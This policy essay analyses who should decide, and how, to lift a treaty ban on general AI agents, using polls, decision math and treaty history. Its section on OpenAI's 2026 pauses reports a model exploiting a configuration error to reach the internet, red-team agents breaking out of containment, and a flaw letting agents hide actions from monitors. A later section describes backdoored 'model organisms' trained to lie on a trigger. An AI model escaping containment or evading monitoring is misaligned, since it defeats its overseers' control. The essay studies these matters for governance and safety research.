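Wording would influence the result too. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", which may have made some of them more cautious. A later poll of 1,007 likely voters, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no restrictions. The results don't necessarily conflict, because many people could support both safe deployment and a ban until deployment can be made safe.

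A regulator might want to consult only people who understand AI. Testing their knowledge would select a more cautious group than asking them to rate it themselves. Bryson Gillette Insights tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually supportive of unrestricted development.

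Companies would also have a strong reason to campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would not let the company build it. Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, so a rule could hardly exclude it, but public support after a well-funded campaign might reflect the budget more than the evidence. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to block AI for ever. Most technologies never had to pass such a test, because their inventors could not plausibly have killed everyone. But the reader is right that people can take a very long time to become enthusiastic about something new.

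The available polls mostly cover Americans, and Finke notes that data on public opinion is sparse in most countries. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so a treaty would need to specify whether each country's public must agree or whether a worldwide majority would be enough.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. The pauses were short and voluntary, but they show how a developer applied its own conditions for resuming.

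OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, for two weeks, on the latest models it meant to release after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller experiments tested its safeguards and helped to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The company didn't publish how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place and judging for itself that it had met them.

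By 20 September OpenAI had paused again, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The August requirements had included better isolation from the internet, so they were either too weak or not fully carried out.

The second pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI ordered teams of its own agents to try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all.

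These repairs dealt with containment, not with what the models were trying to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trained its frontier models without live internet access. Such containment may be a reasonable condition for resuming an experiment in a sealed laboratory, but it would be a poor one for lifting a ban on general agents, which have to operate outside the laboratory to be useful.

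OpenAI again decided when to resume, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

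## Who would decide, and which mistake should the rule guard against?

OpenAI decided for itself whether it had done enough to resume training. A tool-only regime would give such decisions to someone outside the companies. The main candidates are an expert council, a national regulator, a legislature, voters in a referendum, and a council of governments led by the United States and China. None of them has both the technical knowledge to judge the evidence and a clear right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

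Lifting the ban too early could be irreversible. Keeping it too long means losing lives and benefits, but later officials can still end it. This difference is a good reason to demand strong evidence before lifting a ban, though not necessarily to give every member of the deciding body a veto.

### Five possible deciders

Finke considers having the governments that signed a treaty appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the limit only with its approval. The council would understand the technical evidence well, but governments would have few candidates to choose from, many of whom work for AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and cite an Amazon executive who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Companies that wanted the ban lifted could influence council members they had once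 paid or might later hire. Safety researchers whose funding depended on the ban might want to keep it.

Experts have ended a moratorium before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975 they agreed on guidelines for continuing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as an example of a group deciding together whether to do something its members could have done alone. But the microbiologists set rules for laboratory work, whereas a council on superintelligence might have to weigh mass unemployment against extinction. Finke notes that governments could disagree with the council about such priorities or about how cautious to be,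 which would make them less willing to sign.

A national regulator would see more of the raw evidence. Under ControlAI's draft British bill, the Home Secretary, whom the Prime Minister appoints, could send inspectors to test a company's AI system without the company watching. The bill also requires the Home Secretary to show Parliament why the precautions for developers are adequate and no stricter than the threats require, but it does not let the Home Secretary lift the ban. Companies would heavily lobby a regulator that had that power, and its staff might lose their jobs if the ban ended. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public blames them for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they delayed.

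Legislators answer to voters, so they have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. But they depend on others for technical advice and may not see all of it. The British bill would give the government's full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee but only a summary to Parliament as a whole. Companies could lobby legislators or donate to their campaigns, and an agency that wanted to keep the ban could choose which secret evidence to share.

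In a referendum, nobody appoints the deciders, but someone has to write the question. Voters know better than any expert what kind of future they want, but few could assess a safety case, and the richer side could buy more advertising. One country's voters would also be taking a risk for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues describe two problems with letting only those able to carry out a risky project vote on it. Those voters may ignore millions of others who would suffer the consequences, and the vote may be biased towards going ahead, because some people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. A vote among the countries able to build superintelligence would have both problems.

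MIRI's draft treaty gives the decision to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term and could dismiss them early. The Council would be unusually well informed, because the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments, which would also use their own intelligence services. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote. American and Chinese AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby their governments to lift the ban, but both governments might prefer to keep it if it preserved their lead over other countries.

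Both members would have to agree to any lasting change in the limits. Scher and colleagues see this requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax them. It would also let either member block a stricter limit, even if better training methods had made the old one too loose. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a computation limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

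### How sure should they be?

Suppose officials think that superintelligence would be safe with probability q. Let E be the loss if they lift the ban when it is dangerous, and K the loss if they keep the ban when it is safe. Lifting is the better choice only if

qK > (1 − q)E, or q > E / (E + K).

If wrongly lifting the restriction is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the decision-makers need to be at least 90% confident that lifting it is right, or 99% confident if it is 99 times as bad.

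K depends on what happens after officials refuse to lift the ban. Suppose they will know in a year whether superintelligence is safe. A needless delay would then lead to the deaths of at most about 0.75% of people, the share who die in a year, whereas lifting the ban wrongly could kill everyone. That makes E about 133 times K, so officials should be more than 99% confident that superintelligence is safe before they lift the ban. If they had to wait ten years for the answer, about 93% would be enough.

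If further waiting would teach them nothing, they are choosing between lifting the ban now and keeping it for good. This is the earlier comparison with permanent renunciation, in which E is b and K is 1 − b, so the confidence they need to lift the ban is b. Someone who put b at 0.1 would need to be only 10% confident, and would expect those who wanted to keep the ban to prove their case.

So the standard of proof should be strictest while research is still producing answers, and somewhat looser if it stalls.

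The British bill has a similar asymmetry on a small scale. The Home Secretary could add a computing supplier to the register of regulated companies just by giving notice, but would need Parliament's approval to remove one.

### Votes and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues use the name "unilateralist's curse" for what happens when several parties can each take a risky step alone. Nobody has to be selfish or biased. Each party makes an honest estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and whichever is most optimistic goes ahead. If each of N parties has a probability e of wrongly thinking that the ban should end, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lifts it wrongly is

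1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

When e is 5%, this comes to 23% for five parties and 40% for ten.

A veto creates the same problem in reverse. If all five parties must agree, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block a justified decision to lift the restriction 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

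They suggest a majority vote as one remedy. The table shows how different rules would perform for a council of five with the same error rates.

| Votes needed to lift the ban | Chance of lifting it wrongly | Chance of blocking a justified lift |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 26% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 67% |

If superintelligence is as likely to be dangerous as safe at the time of the vote, a simple majority gives the lowest average loss unless wrongly lifting the restriction is more than about 180 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when it is about 14,000 times as bad. At the earlier figure of 133, a majority would be enough, so even a very large difference between the two losses doesn't automatically justify a veto.

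All these results assume independent errors, but real council members would share much of their evidence. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they could all be wrong, and the chance of wrongly lifting the restriction could be close to 5% whether the rule required one vote or five. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would check separately for cheating, which helps, but the technical body would run the official tests of what AI models can do. A second, independent set of tests might add more protection than a third or fourth veto.

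With only two members, MIRI's Council would block a justified lifting of the restriction 36% of the time at the same error rate. The draft allows more countries to join, and each new member with a veto would raise that figure.

A treaty can also unintentionally give its members the power to act alone. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. If one withdrawal would set off a new race, any signatory able to build advanced AI could effectively end the ban by leaving. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, which would make leaving much less tempting.

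Fear of a rival is probably the most likely reason for a mistaken withdrawal. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this helped start Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

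The default also matters. Finke's recommended agreement would end after five years unless the parties accepted conditions for relaxing it or agreed to a two-year extension. Requiring everyone's consent for an extension would make a premature end more likely, because a single government that wrongly thought the danger had passed could block the extension.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict every kind of decision-maker. A party that knows about the curse can demand stronger evidence before it acts alone, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger. In their example, estimates of the benefit are typically off by 1. A party that is the only one able to act should do so on any estimate above zero, but if four parties could each act alone, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1. A government in a hurry to beat a rival seems unlikely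 to make that correction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks who defied their contemporaries may have done more good than harm. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. But the world could survive the mavericks who were wrong, so their record is a poor guide to a decision where one error might be final.

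### Should present governments bind later ones?

The strongest argument for a binding, permanent ban is that future governments are likely to judge worse than people do now. Permanence helps only if that is true, because governments that judge well would keep a temporary ban whenever that was right and could lift it otherwise.

Later decision-makers might be in a worse position to judge whether to lift the ban. The companies could be much richer by then, people could have forgotten the incidents of 2026, and a government could panic about a rival. Opponents could also keep trying to lift the ban and would need to succeed only once. The case for binding later decision-makers now is much like the reason someone who plans to drink gives a friend the car keys beforehand.

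Whether renouncing at the start is better depends partly on how often future governments would lift the ban by mistake. In the earlier example, b was 0.9 and the lowest achievable risk was equally likely to be 2% or 30%. Renouncing at the start is better only if governments would wrongly lift the ban more than 40% of the time when the risk was 30%. If the worse possibility were a 90% risk, renouncing would be better if their error rate exceeded 10%. The argument for permanence is therefore strongest for people who think superintelligence might be almost certain to end in disaster.

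The obvious reply is that present governments know less. They can only guess how hard alignment is and how good life with tools alone would be, whereas governments in 2060 could draw on decades of research and experience. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because a government can understand a risk and still take it to avoid losing a race. But present governments have bad incentives too, and a legislature that permanently renounces superintelligence soon after a scare isn't obviously wiser than one that reconsiders the question calmly 30 years later.

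It would also be hard to make the promise binding, since legislatures can repeal their own laws. Scher and colleagues mention physical measures, not included in their draft, that would make a treaty harder to leave. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or countries could make chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These measures would make it just as hard for a government to leave for good reasons as for reckless ones.

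Distrust of future governments is a better reason to make the restriction difficult to lift than to make it impossible to lift. A law could require a four-fifths majority, for instance, or two votes with an election in between. That would guard against a moment of panic or a successful lobbying campaign, and present governments wouldn't have to be right about the risk for all time. It would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself and would see a later generation's enthusiasm for it as a moral decline.

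### Raising the limit in steps

Finke envisages governments raising the computation limit in steps. At each step, a few licensed developers could train systems somewhat above the old limit, and officials could watch the results before considering the next increase.

MIRI's draft already includes much of the process needed to review the restriction. The technical body could inspect a model during training, order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, and test the finished model to help decide whether the limits should change. It could also permit larger training runs for particular uses, such as medicine, under its supervision.

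Governments could reverse a bad step only if they had prepared for it. Restoring the old limit would stop new training but leave the new models in existence. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of other models, which takes more invasive rules. Developers should therefore keep each new model in monitored facilities and not publish it until officials are satisfied with the results.

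Watching for accidents would provide only weak evidence at first. If 20 licensed systems ran for two years without a serious incident, officials could be 95% confident only that the incident rate was below about 7.5% per system per year. They could learn more by waiting longer or licensing more systems, but waiting would delay the benefits and licensing more systems would increase exposure to the danger.

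The voting rule could make it easier to undo an increase in the limit than to approve one. Raising the limit might take the votes of four of the five members, while any one member could restore the previous limit for 30 days. Somebody would probably use that power unnecessarily now and then, but each mistake would last only a month.

All this depends on officials still being able to reverse a step. A sufficiently capable system might stop them, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows how much training computation would produce a dangerous one. The first steps would produce systems not much stronger than familiar ones, so a majority vote and a year or two of good results might be enough to approve them. Later steps would need much stronger evidence.

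## Should the restriction expire, be reviewed, or run without a date?

If a council cannot agree on whether to lift a ban, a ban with an expiry date ends, while one under periodic review stays in force. Periodic review is therefore safer, since lifting a tool-only restriction too early could be irreversible. But governments are often reluctant to join a treaty with no end date, and the most widely accepted nuclear treaty began with a fixed term.

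### Five endings and one deadlock

Suppose a tool-only regime takes effect in January 2028, and ten years later its members are evenly split over whether to keep it.

Under a *sunset clause*, the regime lapses, because nobody has a majority for renewal.

Under a *review clause*, if the members meet and examine the evidence but don't reach a decision, the regime continues and they try again at the next review.

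With an *event-based ending*, the regime continues until a specified event occurs, such as the passing of a law or a finding by an expert body. If the members disagree about whether the event has occurred, the result depends on who is responsible for certifying it.

With *unlimited duration and a right of withdrawal*, the deadlock leaves the regime in force, but any government can give notice and leave once the notice period ends.

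With *no exit clause at all*, the regime continues and no government has an express right to leave.

Whether a ban ends or continues by default can matter more than how reliably voters judge it. Suppose two bodies, such as two governments or two chambers of a legislature, vote every five years on a ban that is still needed, and each has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way. Under a sunset clause, both must vote to renew the ban, so it survives each vote 81% of the time and has a 12% chance of lasting 50 years. Under a review clause, both must vote to lift the ban, which happens by mistake 1% of the time, so it has a 90% chance of lasting 50 years.

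The review clause does a little worse than the sunset clause once the ban is no longer needed. The two bodies would end the ban at the first vote 81% of the time, compared with 99% under the sunset clause. If they didn't, they could vote again five years later. These figures assume the two bodies make their mistakes independently. If they listened to the same lobbyists, the gap between the clauses would be smaller.

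### Two American sunsets

In September 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" to civilians for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. Although President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, the House of Representatives never voted on one, so the ban lapsed that September. Congress has not restored it.

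Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had the opposite history. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, although members of both parties complained that officials also searched the data for Americans' messages. The deadlines did make Congress reconsider the details. In 2024 an amendment that would have required warrants for most of those searches failed in the House, 212 to 212.

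The difference is probably due to who stood to lose from a lapse. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 constantly and could tell Congress exactly what they would miss. The weapons ban restricted an industry, and its opponents only had to prevent a vote. A ban on general agents would be in much the same position, because companies would profit as soon as it lapsed, while the people it protected could not point to the disasters it had prevented. Two laws are weak evidence for a general rule, but anyone proposing a sunset clause for AI should expect the industry to prefer that legislators do nothing when the date arrives.

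### Nuclear treaties that ran out

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. It had a 15-year term, with five-year extensions if both sides agreed, and it ended in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, did not take effect until February 2011, even though an expiry date is supposed to make negotiators finish on time. For the 14 months in between, neither side could carry out START's inspections.

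New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Finke incorrectly says it was a month before. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides observe the main limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

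President Trump wanted a better agreement that included China. China refused to negotiate because it has only an estimated 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have around 4,000 each, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Nine months later, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that Trump was still pushing for a three-way treaty and China was still resisting.

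A government could let an AI treaty lapse for the same reason, hoping to replace it with one that also bound another rival. It would have less time to change its mind than it would with a nuclear treaty. Experts told Reuters that Russia and the United States could each deploy hundreds more warheads "within a couple of years". AI companies that had stockpiled chips and developed better methods during a ban could start a much larger training run on the day it ended, causing the sudden jump in capability that people call an overhang.

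### A 25-year term that became indefinite

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is the best argument for starting with a fixed term. Its negotiators could not settle on how long it should last. As a compromise, they agreed to hold a conference 25 years after it took effect in 1970 (Selezneva, 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*). A majority of the members would then decide whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods.

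Ending the treaty immediately was not one of the options, but a single short extension would have had much the same effect a few years later. The clause also did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. A treaty on AI should specify this.

When the conference met in New York in April 1995, many countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed by how little the nuclear powers had disarmed. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes these countries' fear that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever without having to answer for it. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, observers before the meeting thought the most likely outcomes were an indefinite extension by majority vote or a series of 25-year terms by consensus.

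Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension gained 111 sponsors, well over half the members. Indonesia and South Africa still got the conference to agree to stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, in return for a decision without a vote. The conference also endorsed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. A Canadian ambassador described the aim as "permanence with accountability".

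Malaysia's delegate was not persuaded. He told the conference that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). He had wanted rolling 25-year terms, which he argued would have amounted to an indefinite extension but given members a legal basis for checking whether the nuclear powers had kept their promises. He pointed out that the two largest arsenals together held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970.

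He had a point about bargaining power. Members could threaten to withhold an extension only once, because the 1995 extension was indefinite. They could still complain at the reviews every five years, and in 2000 and 2010 they obtained further lists of disarmament steps, but the treaty would now continue whether or not they agreed. Kimball and Rydell warn that nobody can take its long-term survival for granted if the goals of 1995 go unmet.

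Countries that gave up general agents might want similar leverage. They could ask the United States and China for access to medical AI tools and use a renewal date to check that they had received it. But threatening to let a treaty lapse works only if people believe the threat, and countries that make believable threats will sometimes carry them out. A lapse of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty would have been dangerous, but the world could probably have recovered. If a lapse of the AI treaty could lead to extinction, threatening one is a very dangerous way to enforce a promise about medical software. Members could withhold money or market access instead.

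### A review that cannot end the ban by accident

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. It is part of the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which countries adopted in 1991 and which took effect in 1998. Starting 50 years later, in 2048, any country with a vote on Antarctic affairs may ask for a conference to review how the protocol is working. If no country asks, or if the conference cannot agree, the ban continues.

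Lifting the mining ban would be hard even then. A majority of all members would have to support the change, including three-quarters of the countries that had a vote when the protocol was adopted, and all of those countries would later have to ratify it. A binding legal system for deciding whether and how anyone may mine would also have to be in force first. But if the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, a country can give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

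The requirement for a replacement system would suit AI particularly well. A tool-only treaty could keep the ban on general agents in place until a licensing system is operating, with inspectors and powers to shut AI systems down. This would prevent a gap like the one between START and New START, though it would not prove that the agents were safe.

Antarctica is an easy case, however. Mining under ice, far from any port, has never looked very profitable, so few governments have had a reason to test the ban. General agents, by contrast, already earn their makers a lot of money.

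### Waiting for Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Bernie Sanders in a draft dated March 2026, has an event-based ending. It would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress enacted laws that met a list of demands. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and include policies to prevent AI from displacing them. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and let nearby communities refuse them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

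If Congress did nothing, or met only some of the demands, the moratorium would continue. A president could veto the new laws to prolong it, but could not end it alone. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's use of water and power, among other things, but nothing in them would trigger an end to the moratorium.

Without the requirement for an express ending, a court might have to decide whether a law really "ensured" that AI would not take people's jobs. But the requirement also makes the list of demands less binding than it looks, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium in one sentence and ignore the list. The list is more useful as a public statement of what the moratorium's supporters want in exchange for lifting it.

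None of these demands requires evidence that anyone can control a general agent. Congress could create an approval process before the officials running it knew how to judge the most advanced systems. The bill shares this weakness with the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would end once a new department had its staff and rules.

### Leaving a treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. In December 2001 President Bush gave notice, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Because the treaty let each government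 decide for itself whether such events had occurred, Russia could not prevent the withdrawal by disputing the reasons.

The treaty had lasted 30 years, twice as long as New START. Its text did provide for unlimited duration, but that was little guide to how long the two governments would want to stay in it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, had a minimum term but no fixed end date. It was to remain in force until 31 December 1936, and then until two years after any member gave notice to end it. No member had to give a reason, and a single notice would end the treaty for all five. Finke gives the minimum term as around 14 years in one sentence and 24 in another, but the treaty's text supports the first figure.

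On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice to end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the close of its minimum term. It objected to the ratios, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, told the Americans that his government considered the treaty's continuation "inadmissible". Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, expressing regret but accepting that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The members held a conference in London, as the treaty required, and Japan walked out of it in January 1936.

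A treaty on AI might provoke the same resentment if it froze an American lead over China, or the two countries' joint lead over everyone else. The members could reduce that danger by setting equal limits. They could also agree that the treaty would stay in force for the rest if one country left, although that would help little if that country was one of the two strongest.

A notice period gives the other members time to respond, and occasionally to persuade the departing government to stay. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then reversed its decision before the notice ran out, though it left in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The treaty requires three months' notice, not six months as Finke states.

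Drafters also have to decide what happens in wartime, when a government would be most tempted to build a powerful general agent. Under the naval treaty, a country at war could suspend most of its obligations. Finke explains that a member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) must instead give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and one at war remains bound until the war ends. The 2017 treaty's rule is better for a tool-only regime, but nobody knows whether governments would obey it under pressure, because no country with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty.

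### A treaty with no exit clause

Leaving out an exit clause makes little difference in domestic law, because a legislature can repeal the rule anyway, but it matters more in a treaty. Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties can always end a treaty if they all consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a single party from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party withdrawing under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

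A member might instead rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must have been unforeseen, must have removed an essential basis for joining and must radically transform the duties that remain. Finke's example, in which a country outside the treaty gains a chance of overtaking the members, would probably fail the first test, because anyone drafting an AI treaty would foresee it.

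Article 60, on serious violations, is the more usable way out. It lets any member suspend its own obligations if another member breaks the treaty in a way that radically changes the position of all the others. A secret project to build superintelligence would fit this description well. So a treaty without an exit clause could still collapse quickly after one country cheated, or after its rivals claimed that it had.

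The main drawback of a treaty that nobody can leave is that fewer governments might join it than would join one with a slow and awkward exit. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on most other subjects. Finke also argues that a government with no lawful exit is more likely to break the rules.

### How often to ask the question

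Every review is a chance to end a ban that people no longer need, but also a chance to end it by mistake. Suppose a council reviews the ban every five years, and each review has a 5% chance of lifting it wrongly. Over 50 years there are ten reviews, and the chance of at least one wrong lift is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With yearly reviews and the same error rate the chance is 92%, and with a review every 25 years it is about 10%.

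Making each review more reliable would be better than holding fewer reviews. With fewer reviews, if the ban became unnecessary just after one of them, people would wait up to 25 years for the next, and some people whom better technology might have saved would die during that wait. To keep the total risk over ten reviews below 5%, the council would need an error rate of about 0.5% per review.

The council could reduce the risk of wrongly lifting the restriction by requiring two favourable reviews in a row. If the reviews' errors were independent, this would cut the risk over 50 years from 40% to about 2%, but it would also delay a justified decision by five years. The second review would have to use new tests, and preferably different experts, because a faulty test would produce the same mistake again. The council could shorten the delay by holding the second review after one year.

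Another disadvantage of a fixed calendar is that companies know when to lobby. Under the Antarctic arrangement, a review happens only when a country asks for one. An AI treaty could also require whoever asks to present new evidence about safety. But a council that never had to meet might never do so, and the ban could then last only because nobody looked at it. A sensible compromise would be a short review of the evidence every few years, with a vote on lifting the ban only if the evidence had changed.

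### Finke's timetable

Finke recommends an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap training computation while a new organisation drafted the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. After five years, the members would vote on these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

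A government unsure about AI risk might accept a five-year restriction when it would refuse an open-ended ban. The five-year term would also give the organisation a deadline for producing its conditions. The members would have to approve the result, so the organisation could not impose its own view, whether very cautious or very relaxed.

But the agreement ends if the members disagree, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every draft, object to the extension and wait, without having to argue that AI was safe. Finke gives a fixed time limit a low grade for accuracy, partly because companies could prepare for the expiry, but then makes one the fallback for the whole scheme. Finke also doesn't explain what would happen if the members were still deadlocked after seven years.

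The ozone convention of 1985, the model for Finke's plan, carried no such risk because it imposed no binding limits. If countries had failed to agree on any, they would have been no worse off than before. Under Finke's plan, a failure to agree would remove limits that were already working.

Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely. The same idea would help with extensions. Extension needed only a majority at the NPT conference, but a simple majority wouldn't work here because the 32 NATO countries could always outvote China, so China would presumably refuse to join. Requiring a majority that included both China and the United States would stop smaller members from ending the agreement, but either of those two countries could still end it.

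The four months' notice is also too short. Finke bases it on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, reasoning that if an outside country had just acquired enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before that country finished building. But members would already have large data centres, and the cap restricts training, not construction, so they could prepare during a longer notice period and start training soon after it ended. Finke reports that the fastest planned schedule for a data centre of the largest size is 12 months, the same notice that MIRI's draft requires. Among 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites, about 70% had notice periods longer than four months.

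Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up, citing the relative success of the naval treaty. That treaty held its members for 14 years without a general right to leave. But one of those members ended it on the earliest date the text allowed, by giving notice just in time.

A small change would fix the worst of these problems. If the members had not agreed on conditions after five years, the cap could stay where it was, and any member could leave on 12 months' notice. Governments would still have a date after which they could leave, but one that wanted to end the restriction would have to withdraw openly instead of just blocking an extension.

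## Can alignment research progress while general agents are prohibited?

Waiting makes superintelligence safer only if researchers learn something in the meantime. A tool-only regime meant to last until they solve alignment might never end if it also stops the research they need to do so.

Most alignment research could continue under a ban on general agents, even with MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. But without an exemption, researchers could no longer study highly capable agents or use them as assistants. Recent experiments suggest that agents can already help fix faults that researchers know how to measure, but it is much less clear whether they could help with the harder problems.

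### What the research needs

| Research | What it needs | Under a ban on general agents | With a 10²⁴ FLOP cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mostly people | Continues | Continues |
| Interpretability | Trained models and access to their internals | Continues | Continues on existing models |
| Small models with a deliberate fault | Modest training runs | Continues | Continues, with approval for the larger runs |
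| Oversight methods | A weaker model and a stronger one | Continues for single answers, not for long autonomous tasks | Continues with existing models |
| Behaviour of highly capable agents | The agents themselves | Stops without an exemption | Stops without an exemption |

Researchers use small models with a deliberate fault much as geneticists use fruit flies, and call them "model organisms". One team might train a model to lie whenever a prompt mentions a certain city, then see whether another team can find the fault without knowing what it is. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's treaty would allow with approval. Adding the fault afterwards takes far less computation. The main weakness of these experiments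 is that a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

Oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at a task. In a typical experiment, a weak model stands in for the human and supplies the training signal for a stronger one. Researchers then measure how much of the stronger model's ability remains despite the weak supervision. These experiments can use existing models, but studying how to supervise an agent through a three-day project requires running the agent.

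Rare failures of agents would be the hardest to study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If a failure occurred in one run out of 500, researchers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

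Some of the proposals would also hinder research that a tool-only regime could safely allow. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want inspectors to check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, which would rule out new and better ways of training a model to be honest. The pause in the American bill would stop companies from fine-tuning the largest models, even to make them behave better. An exemption for safety research would help, though officials would then have to decide what qualifies.

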